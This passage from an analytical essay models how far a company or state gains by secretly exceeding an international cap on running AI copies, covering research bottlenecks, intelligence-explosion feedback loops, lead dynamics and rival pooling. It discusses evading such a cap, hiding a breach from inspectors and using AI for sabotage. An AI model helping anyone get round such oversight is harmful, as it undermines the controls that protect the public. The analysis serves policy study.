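The shift suggests that OpenAI came to value additional coding agents more than other uses of those chips. We can't infer σ from it, because a company with too few copies for its experiments would move chips towards copies whether σ was high or low. But it shows how quickly the best division of chips can change. A cap at twice the number of copies OpenAI was running in January 2026 might have seemed generous then and been very strict by July.

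### An experiment that would settle σ

A laboratory could measure σ by varying the number of copies and the amount of experimental compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial, which could divide teams working on the same research problem into four groups. One group would have the usual resources, another ten times the copies, another ten times the experimental compute, and the last ten times both.

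The group with ten times the usual copies and experimental compute would give the value of λ, because its research effort is ten times the usual amount whatever σ is. If it progressed 3.2 times as fast as the group with the usual resources, λ would be 0.5. Once λ was known, the group with only more copies would show how well copies replace experiments, and the group with only more experimental compute would show whether the two inputs had equal weight at the start.

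A tenfold increase in copies might not be enough to distinguish between values of σ. At λ = 0.5, teams that started in balance and got ten times the copies would progress 1.3 times as fast if σ were 0.5, 1.6 times if it were 0.7 and 1.8 times if it were 1. Random differences between teams could easily hide gaps this small. With a hundred times the copies, the same values of σ would give speedups of 1.4, 1.9 and 3.2.

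The laboratory would also have to find out whether small experiments are enough. It could limit some teams to experiments that use a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run, let others use ten or a hundred times that much, and then try every team's best improvements in a large model. If the improvements from small experiments worked as well as the others, total compute would be the right measure of E. If they failed in the large model, the number of near-frontier experiments would be the better measure, and σ would have to be estimated using that number.

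Training the large models would be the expensive part, and a survey of managers would cost almost nothing by comparison. But Cunningham and colleagues' version of the survey covers only doublings, and for a doubling the possible values of σ give nearly the same answer. With twice the copies and experiments unchanged, research effort rises 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5 and 1.41-fold at σ = 1.

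## How far do data, laboratories and factories hold a defector back?

A defector that wants better AI software can test many of its ideas on chips within hours or days. If it wants a new drug, battery or weapon, it also has to make and test physical things, and extra copies help less with that. Some experiments take a fixed time. A trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes five years, however many copies the defector runs. Laboratories and factories also need machines, materials and buildings, which take time to make and install. Copies also can't look up facts that nobody has measured yet.

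As with experimental compute, a cap on copies leaves compliant rivals free to add laboratories and trials of their own.

### Bottlenecks in the search for a cancer drug

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a long list of tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest, and "machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. How much AI speeds up research then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold everything up. In the model, progress is proportional to

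(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the output of each task. This is the same CES function as for copies and experiments, with θ in place of ρ. At θ = 1 it is an ordinary average, so brilliance at one task makes up for failure at another. The lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks count. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

To design a cancer drug, researchers look for a mutation that drives the disease and work out what the affected protein does. They look for a compound that disrupts the process without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026) imagines that AI does half of these tasks perfectly, instantly and for free, while productivity on the other half stays at 1. The harmonic average of 1 and infinity is 2, so progress only doubles.

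The defector's advantage is smaller still because its rivals have AI too. Suppose the rivals' permitted copies make them ten times as productive as people at the tasks AI can do, and the defector, with k = 10, is a hundred times as productive as people at those tasks. The table shows how fast each side does research compared with research without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Rivals | Defector | Defector's advantage |
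|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 3% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 74% |

This calculation holds everything except AI constant. In Jones's full model, a laboratory that saves money on some tasks can spend it on others. If machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, the harmonic average alone gives a 1.5-fold speedup. Moving the saved third of the budget to the remaining tasks multiplies their output by another 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, and the rest need centrifuges or telescopes, the total is 1.44. If infinitely productive machines did all of the machine tasks and a quarter of the tasks that people now do, research would go four times as fast. With 90% of people's tasks, it would go 225 times as fast. But shifting money helps only if there is something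 to buy, and a new laboratory may take longer to build than the defector's lead lasts.

The range of research tasks AI can do matters more than how productive it is at each one. Jones finds that a tenfold speedup at θ = −1 would require machines to become about 100 times as productive if AI took over 60% of human research tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it took over 80%. Going from 60% to 80% is therefore worth about as much as a tenfold gain in productivity. Extra copies of the same model mostly raise productivity rather than the share of tasks AI can do.

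The evidence for θ = −1 comes mainly from an earlier study in which Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. That study compared teams of people, though, and may not apply to AI. Jones also argues that statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up to match. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but he doesn't expect it to make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times as fast. But each of these tools does one narrow task, while an AI that can read, plan, write code and analyse results can do many. Jones accepts that such an AI could enormously speed up fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics.

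### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model is the source of the standard law of progress, applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". They assume a σ of 0.3 between tasks, which makes bottlenecks even stronger than in the cancer example. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

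(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited free cognitive work, an estimated third of the economy, would raise it by about 18%. That second figure is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ were 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output. The 18% estimate also assumes that office workers stay idle after AI takes their jobs. Output would rise further if they moved into work that AI can't do.

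Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving their machines, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks, because the weak links soon limited the gains from better machines for the old tasks.

Their projections assume that automation also speeds up research, which makes further automation possible. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

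These numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call them preliminary, and they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If tasks were automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an earlier version in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. By July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quoted 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, but predicted at least 30% because automation would come sooner.

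Weak links make a whole economy hard to improve but may make it easier to damage. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that someone who misuses a powerful AI needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system. A defector's extra copies might therefore be more useful for sabotage than for production.

### More code, but few more releases

Even in software, which involves little physical work, more output at one stage does not necessarily lead to more finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

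| What developers produced | With AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage. In a CES production function with equal weights, unlimited code would then raise the next stage's output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

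Users were another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose modestly on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise on any of the four marketplaces. The new apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them.

The study doesn't measure quality directly, so it would miss an improvement in the average release. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't have to attract customers and is what a defector doing AI research would mostly produce. And if copies learn to review code reliably, a σ estimated from human reviewers will be weak evidence about a company where copies do most of the reviewing. The results are better evidence about today's firms than about a firm with a hundred thousand capable copies, though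 they count against measuring a defector's gain by how much code it writes.

### Can copies produce their own data?

AI models learn from data, and running more copies doesn't automatically produce more of the right kind. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One researcher at a leading AI company saw no obvious limit other than data, which they thought "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". The count may understate how much data limits other fields, because the interviews were about automating AI research, where much of the data is already digital.

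Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers, who imagined replacing every employee of an AI company with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI progress between two and 20 times as fast. Most saw the time needed to run experiments on chips as the main constraint. But one also pointed out that a shortage of real-world data severely limits robotics, and that work on protein folding and fusion reactors needs such data to check its results. That data would arrive extremely slowly compared with the speed of the copies.

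The main substitute is synthetic data, which AI models write. Developers can also build practice environments, where a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. Tests can check code and Lean can check proofs, so each success gives the developer a new training example that nobody had to write. One of Forethought's interviewees thought most AI workers would be best used to write training data. Large teams of copies would produce better work than any single copy could, and the next model would learn to match the whole team. A defector could do this on a larger scale than its rivals.

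Copies can produce useful training data only if they can tell good work from bad. A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues considers this a threshold for self-improvement, and says that until fairly recently models couldn't rank their own answers. Another interviewee, a PhD student, argued that models tend to learn what is typical, while the most valuable research ideas are exceptional. Identical copies also share mistakes, so a thousand of them may each add the same error to the training data.

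Synthetic data also can't settle a question about the world that nobody has measured. A simulator can produce millions of attempts by a robot to pick up a cup, but if it gets the friction wrong, the robot learns a grip that fails on real cups. Someone has to collect data from real robots to correct the simulator. How much real-world data a firm can collect depends on how many robots, sensors, patients or customers it has, and a compliant rival might have more than the defector.

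### Three things a defector might want

The physical work that remains depends a great deal on the defector's goal.

| Goal | What copies can do | What remains | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | write, test and repair code | little besides chips and electricity | experimental compute, review, adoption by users |
| New drug or material | choose targets, design candidates, plan and analyse tests | making samples, laboratory tests, trials | laboratory capacity and the length of tests |
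| Larger industrial base | design factories, order parts, schedule work | mining, construction, making machines | how fast factories can produce more factories |

Extra copies help most with software and less with work that requires long physical tests. Suppose that without AI a drug takes ten years to develop, two for reading, planning and analysis and eight for laboratory work and trials. Rivals whose copies do the desk work ten times as fast finish in 8.2 years. A defector whose copies do it a hundred times as fast finishes in 8.02 years, about two months earlier. The defector might choose a better candidate to test, but it would need more laboratories to test many more candidates. Not every goal requires long tests, though. A material for a weapon doesn't have to pass a clinical trial, and a ruthless state could cut safety tests short.

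The search for new materials shows how far AI copies can get by calculation alone. Jones describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that learned from known stable materials and then proposed about ten times as many new ones. This narrows the search, but researchers still have to make the promising materials and measure their properties.

### Getting more from each experiment

Simulation can replace some experiments entirely. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein shapes at a far lower cost than measuring them. But it still depends on earlier experiments, because it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Simulation will probably help most in fields with a long record of measurements or well-understood physics.

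Choosing better experiments saves laboratory time just as it saves chips. If one in ten drug candidates succeeds in trials, and better predictions raise that to one in five, the same laboratories produce twice as many drugs. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much AI research could gain from better choices. One suggested that a few experiments provide most of the value, so AI might find more of them. Another thought that people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Either way, rivals at the cap will already have made the easiest gains.

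The researcher who worried about real-world data suggested using AI labour to design laboratories that return results much faster, and expected them to look quite different from ones built for human staff. An automated laboratory could run for 168 hours a week instead of 40 and get about four times as much work from each machine, but it wouldn't make cells grow faster. The new designs are also only an idea so far.

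### Robots that build robots

The most ambitious way around the physical bottleneck is to have AI-controlled robots build factories, power plants and more robots. An economy's physical capital, its stock of machines and buildings, could then grow without waiting for human workers. How fast it could double depends on how much capital it takes to produce a year's output, how much of that output goes into new capital, and how quickly old capital wears out.

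Jones and Tonetti assume that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, 20% of output goes into new capital, and 5% of the stock wears out each year. New capital then adds 8% to the stock each year, so the stock grows by 3% after wear. The table shows what would happen if the economy invested more, or if its capital became twice as productive, assuming that robots supply all the extra labour.

| Share of output invested | Growth of capital per year | Doubling time |
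|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 23 years |
| 50% | 15% | 5 years |
| 100% | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 100%, with capital twice as productive | 75% | 1.2 years |

A country has to feed its people, so it cannot invest everything it produces. The last two rows are therefore limits rather than forecasts. Better robots and faster construction could shorten the times further.

If capital grows in step with output, published growth forecasts imply a similarly wide range of doubling times for capital. Assuming the population grows 1% a year, capital would double in about 20 years at the 2075 growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, and in about seven years at the 2040 rate in their computer-industry scenario. At the 30% growth that Bayesian Investor expects, it would double in 2.6 years or less.

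Robots don't remove every weak link. Jones and Tonetti say people may have to do some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building. If 5% of the economy always needed people, perfect automation of the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. Output would rise further if people moved from automated jobs into the remaining ones.

A cap on copies could matter more in factories than in laboratories. If every robot needs its own running copy, the cap also limits the number of robots, and a defector that exceeded it could have a far larger factory workforce than its rivals. But it would first have to build those robots, starting with factories no larger than its rivals'. Even if it invested its entire output and doubled its capital every 2.3 years, it would need nearly eight years to expand its industrial base tenfold.

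## Does the defector's lead grow or fade?

If a defector's research effort stays k times that of its rivals, the standard law of progress implies that the defector follows the same path as they do, but k^λ times as fast. Its lead in months keeps growing as long as the breach lasts. But a year's lead is worth little if AI progress has nearly stopped, and a great deal if each advance speeds up the next.

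### The lead in months

Suppose both sides start level and the rivals need T months to reach some level of technology. The defector needs T/k^λ months, so when it arrives its lead in months is

T(1 − k^(−λ))

As before, β drops out. The table shows the lead at a level that the rivals need 24 months to reach.

| Defector's research effort | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 months | 7 months | 10 months |
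| 10 times | 12 months | 16 months | 20 months |
| 100 times | 18 months | 22 months | 23 months |

If rivals take 24 months to reach a given level, a defector can reach it at most 24 months before them, so making a large breach even larger adds little to the lead. At λ = 0.5, going from ten times the effort to a hundred times adds only about five months.

These numbers illustrate a formula and aren't forecasts. They assume that the defector has its full advantage from the first day, that λ is the same at every level of effort, and that the rivals neither respond nor learn from the defector's advances. They also assume that experiments multiply along with copies. If experimental compute instead stays fixed, with σ at 0.5 and the two inputs initially in balance, ten times the copies raise research effort only 1.8-fold. The lead then falls from 16 months to about six at most, because the defector's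 human staff doesn't multiply either. Unlimited copies would raise it to only seven. Under a strict cap that left the rivals with ten times the experimental compute their copies could properly use, the same tenfold breach would give the defector a 14-month lead.

A short breach can give the defector a lasting lead. With ten times the effort and λ = 0.5, it makes as much progress in three months as its rivals make in nine and a half. If inspectors then force it back to the cap, each further step takes it as long as it takes its rivals, so it stays six and a half months ahead unless its advances spread to them.

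### What a lead is worth

Better AI speeds up AI research, but new ideas get harder to find as research advances. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if the first effect is stronger, and more time if the second is.

The table shows the ratio of the defector's algorithmic efficiency to its rivals', assuming the defector has ten times the research effort and λ = 0.5. The rivals' efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

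| How progress goes | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing (each doubling takes 41% longer than the last) | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.5 | approaches 10 |
| Steady | 3.3 | 11 | 116 | keeps growing |
| Accelerating (each doubling takes 13% less time than the last) | 4.7 | 109 | – | infinite after 17 months |

In every case, the defector could do after 8 months what its rivals can do after 24, a lead of 16 months. But if progress is slowing, the two sides' growth rates converge. At first, the defector's efficiency doubles about every two and a half months and its rivals' about every seven and a half. Two years later, the doubling times are about 11 and 16 months, so the defector is still pulling ahead, but only slowly.

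If progress accelerates, the formula eventually gives infinite efficiency, which is impossible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, suggests treating such a result as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that date. One possibility is a limit on how efficient software can get. Suppose the best possible algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient as today's, and progress accelerates as in the table until it reaches that limit. The defector would reach it after 13 months, when it would be about 260 times as efficient as its rivals. The rivals would reach it after 41 months, closing the gap.

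Feedback also shortens T. If automated research let the rivals do in six months what would otherwise take them 24, the defector's lead at that level of technology would shrink from 16 months to four. The defector would have a larger advantage in capability at any given moment but less time to use it before the rivals had the same technology.

Both sides may be unable to tell in time whether progress is steady or accelerating. After six months, the rivals' efficiency would have grown 1.73-fold if progress were steady and 1.79-fold if it were accelerating, a difference far too small for today's measurements to detect. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) lists early detection among the questions that can't be answered with the standard law, along with the uncertainty in an explosion's date and the effect of delays in deploying new systems.

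### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for AI progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The effect of capability on research effort is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves. The effect of efficiency on capability is how much better the next AI becomes when algorithms improve. If any of these three is weak, the whole feedback loop is weaker.

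If AI does all the research and its useful labour grows in proportion to efficiency, the last two terms together equal one, which gives the earlier condition, λ > β. People still do much of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the terms separately. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the return to research 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

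The gain so far appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. If AI had not made Anthropic's engineers more productive when 3.7 Sonnet was released, and had given them the reported fourfold gain by the time of Opus 4.8, their productivity rose about 9% per point.

The 9% figure looks too high. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, refers to a different model (Claude Mythos Preview), and covers only human work. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that one index point is worth at most about 35% more copies, so a point could add 15% to total effort only if copies made up at least half of research spending.

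But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the last four points had doubled research effort, the current gain would be about 17% per point, enough for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. At the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a gain of 9% would already exceed it. But the threshold would be higher if research effort has grown more than threefold, which it may have, since OpenAI and others have rapidly expanded their use of agents. It is therefore plausible, but far from certain, that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining.

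### Estimates for a more automated future

A defector will probably have copies that can do more of the research than today's can. Tadepalli examines what would happen then, as do Chan and colleagues, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate it in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The three analyses rest on quite different assumptions.

| Estimate | Who does the research | Experimental compute | Return to research | Result |
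|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | people and today's AI | included in research effort | 1 | 9% gain per point, below the 15% threshold |
| Tadepalli | AI does a growing share, but never everything | left out | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | acceleration in 49% of simulations |
| Forethought | AI does everything | fixed, but labour can replace it (σ = 1) | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | about a 60% chance of over three years' progress in one year |
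| Chan and colleagues | AI does everything | no bottleneck | 1.2 to 1.9 | ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years |

Tadepalli's estimate, from late October 2026, is the newest. He finds that acceleration requires AI both to become more efficient, so that the same chips do more research on the tasks it can already perform, and to become capable of more tasks. Efficiency alone is limited by his ceiling on research capacity, while new capabilities alone spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

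Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress would slow if that figure were below two. Capability exceeds its threshold by a wider margin, with an estimated return of 3.45, but the interval from 0.60 to 8.22 extends below the threshold. In 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, both capability and efficiency improved fast enough 49% of the time. In another 37%, only capability did. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

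Most of the known uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, ranging from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Progress never accelerated by itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. His results don't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop. If researchers need many experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, the 49% estimate is too high.

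Forethought's simulation starts from the company that its interviewees imagined, with 30 fast copies in place of each employee. Software progress jumps to between two and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of eight. Feedback then speeds up or slows down progress until software approaches a limit between a million and ten quadrillion times its initial efficiency.

The simulation gives a 57% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance of fitting in at least ten. Feedback contributes little to these numbers. Forethought counts software as half of recent progress, so three years of total progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Under its assumptions, the initial jump alone has a 60% chance of being that large, and a 17% chance of being large enough for ten years of progress.

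At Forethought's median values, feedback makes each doubling of software efficiency only about 3% quicker than the last. Once software has completed a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and its limit, the return to research falls below one and progress begins to slow. The median return of 1.2 also depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden began with 1.4 from research on computer vision, raised it to 4 to allow for smarter AI and improvements after the initial training, then lowered it to 1.2 because the number of chips is fixed and good ideas will run short. Each adjustment is larger than the 0.2 gap between the median and the threshold of one.

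The initial jump gives a defector no advantage if compliant rivals can automate their research within the cap. Under Forethought's median assumption about parallel work, ten times as many copies with the same experimental compute would double the pace of software progress. Progress that takes the rivals 24 months would then take the defector 12, giving it a 12-month lead.

Chan and colleagues expect much stronger feedback. They use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality takes 24% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months.

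Much of that speed comes from the high value of λ. At 1.4, doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast, which implies that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. If λ were 0.5 and the return to research stayed the same, each doubling would take only 9% less time than the last, and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 44 months. The value of λ matters even more for a breach of the cap. Ten times the effort makes the defector 25 times as fast as its rivals at λ = 1.4, but about three times as fast at λ = 0.5.

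The historical data may also exaggerate the return to research. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends below one. The estimates may also understate the return, because most of them ignore improvements made after the initial training, and more capable AI may be worth more than any number of weaker copies.

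These results are partly compatible, because progress may not be self-sustaining with today's AI but may become so once AI does nearly everything. The remaining disagreements are about experiments and how quickly progress accelerates. Forethought and Chan et al. use similar figures for returns to research, but they make different assumptions about parallel work. As a result, each doubling is 3% quicker than the last in one analysis and 24% quicker in the other.

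### How fast the loop can turn

In these models, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone has to develop the improvement, train or modify an AI model, and put that model to work before it can help produce the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He shows that if the generation time is fixed, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements get. For that to happen, the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

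Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord's simplest example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate keeps rising with A, but A never becomes infinite. A similar pattern would occur if efficiency squared with each three-month generation, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. A defector six months ahead would be two generations ahead, so when it reached 65,536, its rivals would be at 16, and it would be about 4,000 times as efficient. A six-month lead can therefore be huge even if efficiency never becomes infinite, though improvements may not grow this way.

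Extra copies may do little to shorten the training cycle. If a training run takes three months, a defector can put more improvements into each new model, but it can't start the next run much sooner than its rivals. Its pace then won't simply rise by k^λ, and the lead formula will overstate its lead. Companies can partly get around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by using better algorithms to shorten the runs.

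The loop can also run out of things to improve. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and copies are good at improving only one of them. Even if they make that process free, training still costs half as much as before, so overall efficiency can only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and some of these have little room for progress. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A defector would reach the end of such a spurt first, then its rivals would catch up while it worked on the harder part.

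Acceleration could also be confined to the skills that AI research needs. Copies might become extremely good at optimising code and solving maths problems while improving more slowly at work where success is hard to measure. A defector could then have a rapidly growing lead in algorithms but a much smaller economic lead.

### Money and chips

More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with technological feedback, in which advances in one field help research in others. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite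 growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition as a sum of three loops:

research loop + loop through training chips and data + loop through chips for copies and experiments > 1

For example, a research loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade if it acted alone. If the other two loops had strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. An estimate that holds chips constant may therefore show no self-sustaining acceleration even when the three loops together would produce it.

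The economic loops are slower, however, because companies have to build data centres and factories. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that spending on chips and data rises in step with output, which politics may prevent. They cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. So far AI has had little measurable effect on the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

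An AI company can buy chips with its own revenue, so it doesn't have to wait for the whole economy to grow. Revenue at leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending. A defector with visibly better products could attract more of this investment and buy chips that its rivals wanted, which would raise k over time. Hiding the breach would make this harder. Compliant rivals also have customers and investors, so the economic loop widens the gap only if the defector's extra copies bring in more money than they cost.

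### When only the defector can add copies

The lead formula assumes a constant k, but k grows under a fixed cap because only the defector can turn efficiency gains into more copies. Tadepalli compares such gains to population growth among AI researchers. The defector's progress could then sustain itself while its rivals' progress slows.

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and research effort depends only on the number of copies. A defector starts with as many copies as its rivals, but uses each gain in software efficiency to run more copies on the same chips, while its rivals stay at the cap. Efficiency again starts out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year.

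| Time | Rivals' efficiency | Defector's efficiency | Defector's excess factor, k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 4.4 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 years | 10 | 81 | 81 |

After two years, the defector's rivals reach a level that it passed eight months earlier, even though it began with no extra copies and bought no chips. It now has nine times as many copies as they do, and its lead is growing faster than any formula with a constant k would predict.

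This example overstates the effect, because the rivals could put their own efficiency gains to other uses. The defector's loop would also weaken if its copies grew faster than its experiments. When copies and experiments are in balance and σ is 0.5, making every copy 1% more productive adds 0.5% to research effort. With ten times as many copies and the same number of experiments, the same improvement adds only 0.09%.

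If the cap rose in line with software efficiency, the rivals' workforce could grow too. The defector would keep the advantage it gained by initially exceeding the cap, but better software alone would no longer increase k.

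## Can compliant rivals catch up with the defector or outweigh it together?

A defector that runs three times its permitted number of copies has three times as many as any one compliant rival, but four such rivals would have more in total if they pooled their research. At λ = 0.5, the pool would do research twice as fast as a single compliant firm, and the defector 1.7 times as fast.

The pool does even better if people and experiments matter, because four rivals have four research staffs and four sets of experimental chips, while the defector has multiplied only its copies. When copies and experiments start in balance and σ is 0.7, multiplying copies by ten raises the defector's research effort 2.4-fold, and multiplying them by a hundred raises it 3.7-fold. Four rivals that shared everything would have four times the effort of one, more than the defector has in either case. But if a strict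 cap made copies scarce, a tenfold breach would raise the defector's effort 4.2-fold, slightly more than the pool's.

The number of compliant rivals therefore matters as much as the size of the breach. If only two superpowers sign an agreement and one breaks it, the other has no other signatory to pool resources with.

### What sharing requires

To combine their efforts, four firms would have to share code, data and weights as they worked, because publishing a finished model every few months isn't enough. They would also have to divide up the research in advance and report failed experiments so that the others didn't repeat them. Firms have good reasons to resist this. They compete on these secrets, competition law may forbid the arrangement, and each firm gains by contributing little and taking what the others produce.

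Duplication quickly weakens a pool. Suppose four firms pool their work, and a third of each firm's work duplicates the others'. Together they contribute 4 × ⅔ of distinct work plus the shared third, which equals the work of three firms and only matches a defector with three times one firm's effort. If half the work is duplicated, the pool equals only 2.5 firms. Training one frontier model together instead of four would save little. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and at that rate the pool would free about 7% of its chips. Most of the savings would have to come from not repeating experiments.

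The pool might also include the defector. If the other firms don't know it has broken the cap, it can use their results and keep its own secret. With three times the effort of each of the other four firms, it would draw on seven firms' worth of research while they drew on only four, and at λ = 0.5 it would go about 32% faster than they did. Open publication has the same drawback, since the defector can read it too.

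Chinese AI developers come closest to rivals actually pooling their work. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) reports that most of them publish their models' code and weights, and that developers have built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong credits this openness with keeping China close to the frontier despite its shortage of chips. But Chinese developers also learn from American models, so it's hard to tell how much they gain from sharing with one another.

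### How copying limits a lead

Rivals can read about, imitate or steal the defector's advances, or buy its products, instead of discovering everything themselves. If they can reproduce any advance D months after the defector makes it, the lead can't stay above D months. The table applies this limit at a level of technology that the rivals would need 24 months to reach alone, with λ = 0.5.

| Defector's research effort | Lead without copying | Copying takes 12 months | Copying takes 4 months |
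|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 16 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 12 months | 4 months |

A larger breach still gives the defector a larger advantage in capability, because it makes more progress in those four months. With ten times the effort, it makes as much progress in four months as its rivals would make alone in nearly 13. If progress is steady and the rivals' efficiency would triple in a year without copying, the defector's algorithms stay about 3.2 times as efficient as theirs with ten times the effort, and about 39 times as efficient with a hundred times the effort. If the rivals couldn't copy, ten times the effort would make the defector's algorithms 116 times as efficient as theirs after two years.

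Copying the defector's software also doesn't increase the number of AI copies rivals can run, so the defector can still run k times as many.

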